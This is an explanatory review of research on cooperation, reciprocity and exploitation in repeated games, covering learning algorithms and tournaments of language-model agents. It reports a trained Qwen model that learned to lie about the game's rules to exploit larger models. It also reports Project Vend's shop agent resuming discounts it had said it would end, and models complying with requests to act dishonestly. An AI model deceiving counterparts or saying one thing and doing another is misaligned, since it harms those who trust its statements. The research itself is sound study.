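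To guard against exploitation, LAFF also tests whether the best reply it has learned earns less than a chosen fairness threshold. If so, it stops accommodating the opponent, offers the fair split instead and punishes any deviation from it. An extortioner who left LAFF with 1.91 points a round would therefore soon lose its cooperation.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two results, both of which hold with high probability. LAFF's total regret over n rounds grows roughly in proportion to n^(2/3), so its regret per round shrinks toward zero. And an opponent with an exploitative fixed strategy can't average more than its share of the fair split by any fixed margin in the long run. The results rest on several assumptions:

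- Both players know the payoffs and can use a shared random signal, for example to take turns.
- Opponents with fixed strategies never rule out a move completely. This excludes grim trigger, which would never forgive the defections LAFF makes while learning.
- Limited punishment can enforce a fair split.
- Adversaries must not earn close to the fair share or more when LAFF plays for its security level, since LAFF may treat those who do as exploiters.

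The guarantee against exploitation also covers only opponents with fixed strategies, so it does not cover one like M-FOS, which changes its strategy to steer the learner.

In experiments with 11 games of 200,000 rounds, LAFF's regret leveled off in most games. In three of them, it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against some opponents, which DiGiovanni and Tewari think may reflect poorly tuned tests for changing stages. They also had LAFF play seven other algorithms. One of these, Bully, demands the split that suits it best. The table gives average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two possible first players:

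| First player | Its reward against Bully | Bully's reward | Its reward against LAFF | LAFF's reward as second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LAFF | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Bully earned slightly more than LAFF against Q-learning, but much less against LAFF. LAFF also earned less by resisting Bully than Q-learning did by giving in, which earned it 0.68. Among these eight algorithms, no user could gain by switching away from LAFF if the other user chose LAFF. But Bully against Q-learning was also an equilibrium, and if both users chose Bully, each would earn less than 0.5.

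DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that LAFF sometimes punishes opponents who gain nothing from their behavior. It may also fail to cooperate with an algorithm that uses a different but reasonable standard of fairness.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues simplified opponent shaping so that it no longer requires simulating the opponent's learning steps. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a round's moves turn out for a player than the player could have expected beforehand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent makes an action more likely if its own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

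A*(t) = A₁(t) + βw · [Σ w^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k, A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage, and β sets the strength of the added term. The weight w makes recent rounds count more.

The term follows from the assumption that the opponent is more likely to choose actions from which it expects a higher reward. The agent can therefore encourage an action by rewarding it. It should favor actions that benefit the opponent after the opponent has helped it, and actions that harm the opponent after the opponent has hurt it.

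Take two players who cooperate at random half the time, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An opponent's cooperation is worth 1.75 points more than expected to the agent, and its defection 1.75 points less. The agent's own moves affect the opponent in the same way. With β = 1 and w = 0.9, this is how the agent would evaluate cooperating:

| Opponent's last move | Own advantage of cooperating | Added term | Total |
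|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.75 | +2.48 | +1.73 |
| Defected | −0.75 | −2.48 | −3.23 |

The agent learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat does. When β is below about 0.3, the added term is too weak and the agent learns to defect in both cases.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA contain terms of a similar form, so the older methods were already aligning advantages indirectly. They also prove that the added term has no effect when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, such as permanent mutual defection. The method can lead untrained agents toward reciprocity, but it does not help two agents stop defecting once they have settled into it.

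In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents' behavior closely resembled tit-for-tat. In a negotiation game where two players divide items that they value differently, ordinary learners demanded as much as possible of every item. Learners trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always made the maximum demand. They opened with high demands and became cooperative over later rounds, so they were not nice in Axelrod's sense.

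In the hardest test, seven players shared apple bushes that stop regrowing if picked bare. Five of the players were copies of the tested agent and two were exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues used the best of ten training runs, following the rules of an earlier contest, so a typical run may do worse.

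Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. They note that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Advantage Alignment needs much less computation, but the agent has to know the other players' advantages during training, though not afterward.

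### Working out what kind of partner one has

An Advantage Alignment agent responds to how well it has been doing and does not try to classify its opponent. LAFF in effect classifies its opponent by ruling out one target after another, which is possible because its designers specified the classes in advance. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether an agent can reliably learn to cooperate without restrictive assumptions about how its partners learn, and concluded that it largely cannot.

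External regret, the usual measure of a learner's success, makes the problem worse. It compares what a player earned with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. A player who defects in all 200 rounds against tit-for-tat earns 204 points and has no external regret, because defecting was the best response to one cooperative move followed by 199 defections. Cooperating throughout would have earned 600, since tit-for-tat would then have cooperated too.

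*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. It compares the player's actual score with the best score possible in hindsight when every player can respond to earlier moves. By this standard, the defector in the example has a regret of about 400 points. The new measure is harder to minimize because the players' memories make the problem non-convex, so a series of small improvements can end at a strategy that is far from the best. The paper offers several workarounds, including linear approximations. In games such as the stag hunt, where cooperating is best for both players but risky for a player who does it alone, learners that used the new measures found more rewarding cooperative outcomes.

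Even a good classifier can misclassify an opponent that anticipates it. M-FOS begins by playing tit-for-tat, so an agent that relied on its early moves would classify it as a reciprocator and might stop checking.

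## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

Unlike the agents in the last section, which started with no knowledge of the game and learned a strategy by playing it, a language model has usually been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma before its first move. In most experiments, a researcher describes the payoffs in words, lists the moves so far and asks the model for its next move. The model does not learn from one match to the next, so its play depends on its earlier training, the prompt and what it can infer about its opponent in a few rounds.

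### Evidence from older models

Two early studies tested models that are now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues found that after its opponent defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of a ten-round match, much as grim trigger would. In *Nicer than humans*, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random at a fixed rate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated occasional defections, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

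Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments with GPT, Gemini and Claude models, varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and collected 32,000 written explanations of moves. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's (2026) summary, the Gemini models were aggressive and exploited cooperative opponents, while the OpenAI models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which badly hurt their results.

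Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, but the tournament is less informative than its size suggests. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The prompt named the game and asked the model to choose "cooperate" or "defect". Singh and colleagues report that the language models did as well as tit-for-tat or better, but they don't name the models.

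They also contradict themselves on whether the models adapted to a change of opponent faster than their ten human participants. One of their scores looks impossible. They report that the model cooperated in 81.4 percent of moves against fixed strategies and averaged 4.25 points, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37, even if its opponent never defects.

### Which models exploit cooperators?

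Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*, compared 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He tested them in April 2026 or earlier. The prompt included the payoffs, the full history and the number of rounds, which was ten in most games. He labelled the two moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, and changed the letters at random between matches.

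Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, five times in each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed strategies included always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and ten others.

The larger Claude models cooperated in every round against always-cooperate, but far less often against always-defect. Over ten rounds against always-cooperate, they scored 30 points, while constant defection would have scored 50. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated with any opponent. Rarely cooperating exploits always-cooperate, but against tit-for-tat, constant defection scores less than half as much over ten rounds as cooperation does.

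No model consistently cooperated with defectors. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after the opponent cooperated and after it defected. The last column is calculated here for a long match with the usual payoffs, assuming the model follows only these two rates.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
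| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Cooperate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Cooperate |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | Cooperate |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | Alternate |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | Defect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Defect |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Defect |

If a model cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects, the opponent averages 3p points per round by always cooperating, 1 + 4q by always defecting and (1 + 4p + 3q)/2 by alternating. Always cooperating is the best reply to 13 of the 25 models, so the other 12 are exploitable.

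GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o Mini have nearly the same overall cooperation rate, but an opponent gains by occasionally defecting against GPT-4o Mini and not against GPT-5.4, so a model's overall rate is a poor guide to whether it can be exploited. The most forgiving of the 25 models, Ministral 14B, cooperated after 24 percent of defections, below the one-third limit for generous tit-for-tat. But it cooperated after only 48 percent of its opponent's cooperative moves, so the opponent had little to lose by defecting. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation.

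These rates are rough estimates because they combine ten games and all opponents. Only four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas. In two of those, defecting alone is worth 6 or 7 points and mutual cooperation is worth 3, so players do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, so it would fall into the same category. To tell the two strategies apart, one has to see how a model responds when an opponent defects and then cooperates again.

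### The last round and the next model

Some models cooperated much less in round 10, which they knew was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of cases in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in both rounds, at 56 percent in round 9 and 57 percent in round 10.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, though he accepts that they may just not reason backward from the last round. Either way, cooperating in the last round instead of defecting lowers a model's score by at most 2 points a match at the usual payoffs.

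Affonso also found large changes from one generation of models to the next. Cooperation rose in Google's Flash line, from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell among OpenAI's smaller models, from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Defections by the OpenAI models less than doubled, from about 50 to 94 percent of moves. His figures therefore don't support his warning that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

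Comparisons between small and large models need similar care. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40 percent of moves and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72 percent, but they faced different opponents. In the rounds used to measure their responses, Haiku's opponents had just cooperated half the time and Opus's 72 percent of the time. After an opponent cooperated, Haiku cooperated 69 percent of the time and Opus 93 percent, so the difference in opponents explains only part of the gap.

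None of the studies in this section tested the leading models of late 2026. Because the shifts have been so large, and in both directions, results for one model are a poor guide to its successor. Affonso's models also had no instructions from an employer, and such instructions could easily outweigh a model's usual behavior. He cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, while people complied with 42 percent.

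### Strategies that models write in advance

A language model can also write a complete strategy before the match and have a program carry it out. Zúñiga Bolívar tested this in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a method that Willis and colleagues had developed for older models. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. The strategies then played 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs.

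When asked for cooperative strategies, the models wrote strategies that reciprocated. When the prompt openly described the game, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in every round and with its aggressive strategies in fewer than 3 percent of rounds. The aggressive strategies averaged only 1.08 points a round against the cooperative ones, which averaged 3 against each other.

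Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for each match. Attitudes that scored well spread until all the players shared one. The table gives results for the same open prompt, as the share of 500 simulations in which the aggressive attitude took over. In the columns with noise, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

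| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| *Chance alone* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggression spread far less often than it would by chance, even when aggressive players began as a large majority. Noise removed much of this disadvantage but seldom gave aggressive players an advantage. Only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt ended above 67 percent in the last condition, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

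When Zúñiga Bolívar asked the four models to criticize and rewrite their strategies, every model's aggressive strategies improved relative to its cooperative ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies rose from 1.89 to 2.82 points a round against its cooperative ones. In populations with an aggressive majority and no noise, takeovers rose from 12 to 59 percent.

The developer's effect is hard to judge. The two Google models differed considerably from each other, and each developer's model translated its own strategies into code, so programming skill may account for some of the differences. Results may also change in larger populations. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues found worse outcomes with newer models when they simulated hundreds of agents that copied one another.

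### Have the models simply read about tit-for-tat?

Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of Axelrod's tournaments, so a model that plays like tit-for-tat may be repeating well-known advice. Its play would still predict its behavior in another prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily in a situation it doesn't recognize as one.

Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with letters, but a model could still recognize the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Zúñiga Bolívar's prompt disguised the game as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation. The models wrote strategies for that situation and then translated them back into the game. With this prompt, in populations that began with equal numbers of each attitude and had no noise, aggressive takeovers became more common for all four models, rising from 2 to 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2 to 12 percent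 for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14 to 19 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2 to 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies did particularly badly with the disguised prompt, averaging 0.99 points a round against its aggressive strategies, which averaged 1.80. With the open prompt, both sides averaged 1.24. Some of the resistance to exploitation therefore seems to depend on recognizing the game, although mistakes in translating the strategies could have contributed to the gap.

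### The same game with larger or smaller numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs, because the best replies and the value of w needed for cooperation stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, first released in January 2026 and later revised to cover newer models.

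Han and colleagues had each of five models play ten-round matches against copies of itself. The prompt included the number of rounds, a description of a criminal interrogation with two choices, Option A and Option B, and an instruction to keep one's total penalty low. The penalties were 0 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied these by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They ran 10,000 matches in all.

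The first two columns of figures give the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten penalty sizes. The last two show how many percentage points higher a model's cooperation rate was when it was told it was cooperative than when it was told it was selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", penalties of 1 or less | Effect with larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
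| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models changed their behavior with the size of the penalties. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. When Han and colleagues averaged the models, the range shrank to 15 points because some of the changes canceled out.

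Instructing models to be cooperative often made them less cooperative. In a story about an interrogation, a model might take "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, which would favor defecting against the other prisoner. This could explain Qwen3's behavior, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed their response once the penalties were larger. Han and colleagues did not identify the cause.

A model could produce these results without reasoning badly about the game. It might be pursuing a goal other than low penalties, such as acting out the personality in its instructions, and that goal would not weaken when the penalties shrank. The comparison between languages is also uncertain, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but instructed the model to maximize its reward. Each language's wording stayed the same when the numbers changed, so this mismatch can't explain the effect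 of changing them.

Han and colleagues also compared each player's moves with four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. Most matches fitted none of them exactly. In 95 percent of the cases their method labeled as closest to tit-for-tat, the player departed from each of the four strategies at least once. A model's next choice generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Ten rounds of play that look roughly reciprocal are therefore weak evidence that a model will keep punishing defection.

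### What ordinary training does to cooperation

Unlike a prompt, which can change behavior for one conversation, further training changes the model itself. In a study first released in November 2025, Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play three ten-round games against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own score. The models became greedy in all three games.

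The simplest game was a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, moves labeled A and B, and no mention of the game's name. The models cooperated some of the time at first, but training lowered their average score toward 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. They simultaneously state how much of each item they want. If they ask for more of an item than there is, each gets a share in proportion to their request. Their combined payoff is highest if each item goes to whoever values it more, but a player can always ask for everything.

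Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player whose hand wins and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. They learn each other's hand and request before the next round.

If both players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes every coin, they score 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each and score 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. If only one is always greedy, that player averages 52.5 and the other 25. Over many rounds, this is a prisoner's dilemma with very little temptation to defect. A greedy player gains 2.5 points a round if the other stays cooperative, but if both are greedy, each averages 22.5 less than if both had cooperated. Ordinary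 training still led to an average of 27.5, the result when both players are greedy.

### How a small model learned to deceive larger ones

Piche and colleagues next trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters against an opponent that did not learn, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model did poorly in Trust-and-Split at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

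GPT-OSS-120B's opponent lied about the rules as part of its method. In one kind of exchange, the opponent held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock. The opponent claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but didn't consider whether the opponent might be deceiving it.

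The same training worked against GPT-5 Nano, though it took about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran this test only once because of its cost, and averaged the GPT-OSS-120B result over three runs. Both OpenAI models used a low reasoning setting, so they might have caught the lie with more reasoning. Still, they saw the hands and requests after every round and could have stopped trusting the other player. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in his games, where it chose between two letters, yet here it gave away coins. A model that readily defects in such games can evidently still be swayed by a false argument.

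### Training that made cooperation more robust

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 with Advantage Alignment, which encourages a player to help opponents who have helped it and harm those who have harmed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with players that always cooperated. They lost the first round to players that always defected, and then defected as well.

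The table gives average scores per round in the other two games. Where two numbers appear, the first is the score of the agent named at the left. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the defector followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained the cooperator on the players' combined score and the defector on its own score.

| Game and agent | With a copy | With a cooperator | With a defector |
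|---|---|---|---|
| **Split No-Comm** | | | |
| Cooperator | about 128 | about 128 | 68.3 to 141.7 |
| Defector | 82.5 | 141.7 to 68.3 | 82.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 134.0 to 102.7 | 82.0 to 86.5 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | | | |
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Defector | 27.5 | 50.6 to 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 to 37.1 | 26.2 to 30.0 |

The trained agents lost little to defectors, and opponents scored higher by cooperating with them. In Trust-and-Split, a defector averaged 30.0 points against them and a cooperator averaged 37.1. In Split No-Comm, the figures were 86.5 and 102.7. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to score well against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate.

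Unlike tit-for-tat, the trained agents took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points this way, compared with the 128 that steady cooperation would have earned. In Trust-and-Split, they earned more than their partners but less than another cooperator would have earned in their place.

Two of the eight training runs failed in Trust-and-Split and produced greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5 points with their copies, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, so the results for Qwen don't show that the method will work for models in general.

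Piche and colleagues also tried telling an untrained model to follow tit-for-tat. They defined cooperation and defection for each game and stressed that the model must follow the strategy exactly. It roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but the instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games. This is stronger evidence than the results with neutral labels that knowing about tit-for-tat is different from being able to use it.

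### Helpfulness without a defect button

Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear which actions count as defection. Piche and colleagues mention a case from 2025 in which automated programs gathered training data from small code-hosting websites. Each program was only downloading files, but together they sent so many requests that some of the sites went offline.

Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) shows how customers can exploit an agent that tries to be helpful. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give some items away. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, and the shop lost money overall.

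When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and so qualified for the staff discount, the agent agreed that this was a problem and announced it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again. The agent dealt with the same customers each day and could have refused them, so it had much of what a reciprocator needs. But it is normal for customers to ask for discounts, and tit-for-tat has no rule for deciding when such a request becomes exploitation.

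The experiment involved one model that newer ones have since replaced, and some employees deliberately tried to make it misbehave, so it can't show how often a shop run by a current model would fail in this way. The agent's losses came from giving in to one polite request after another, which a test of its response to open defection would not have revealed.
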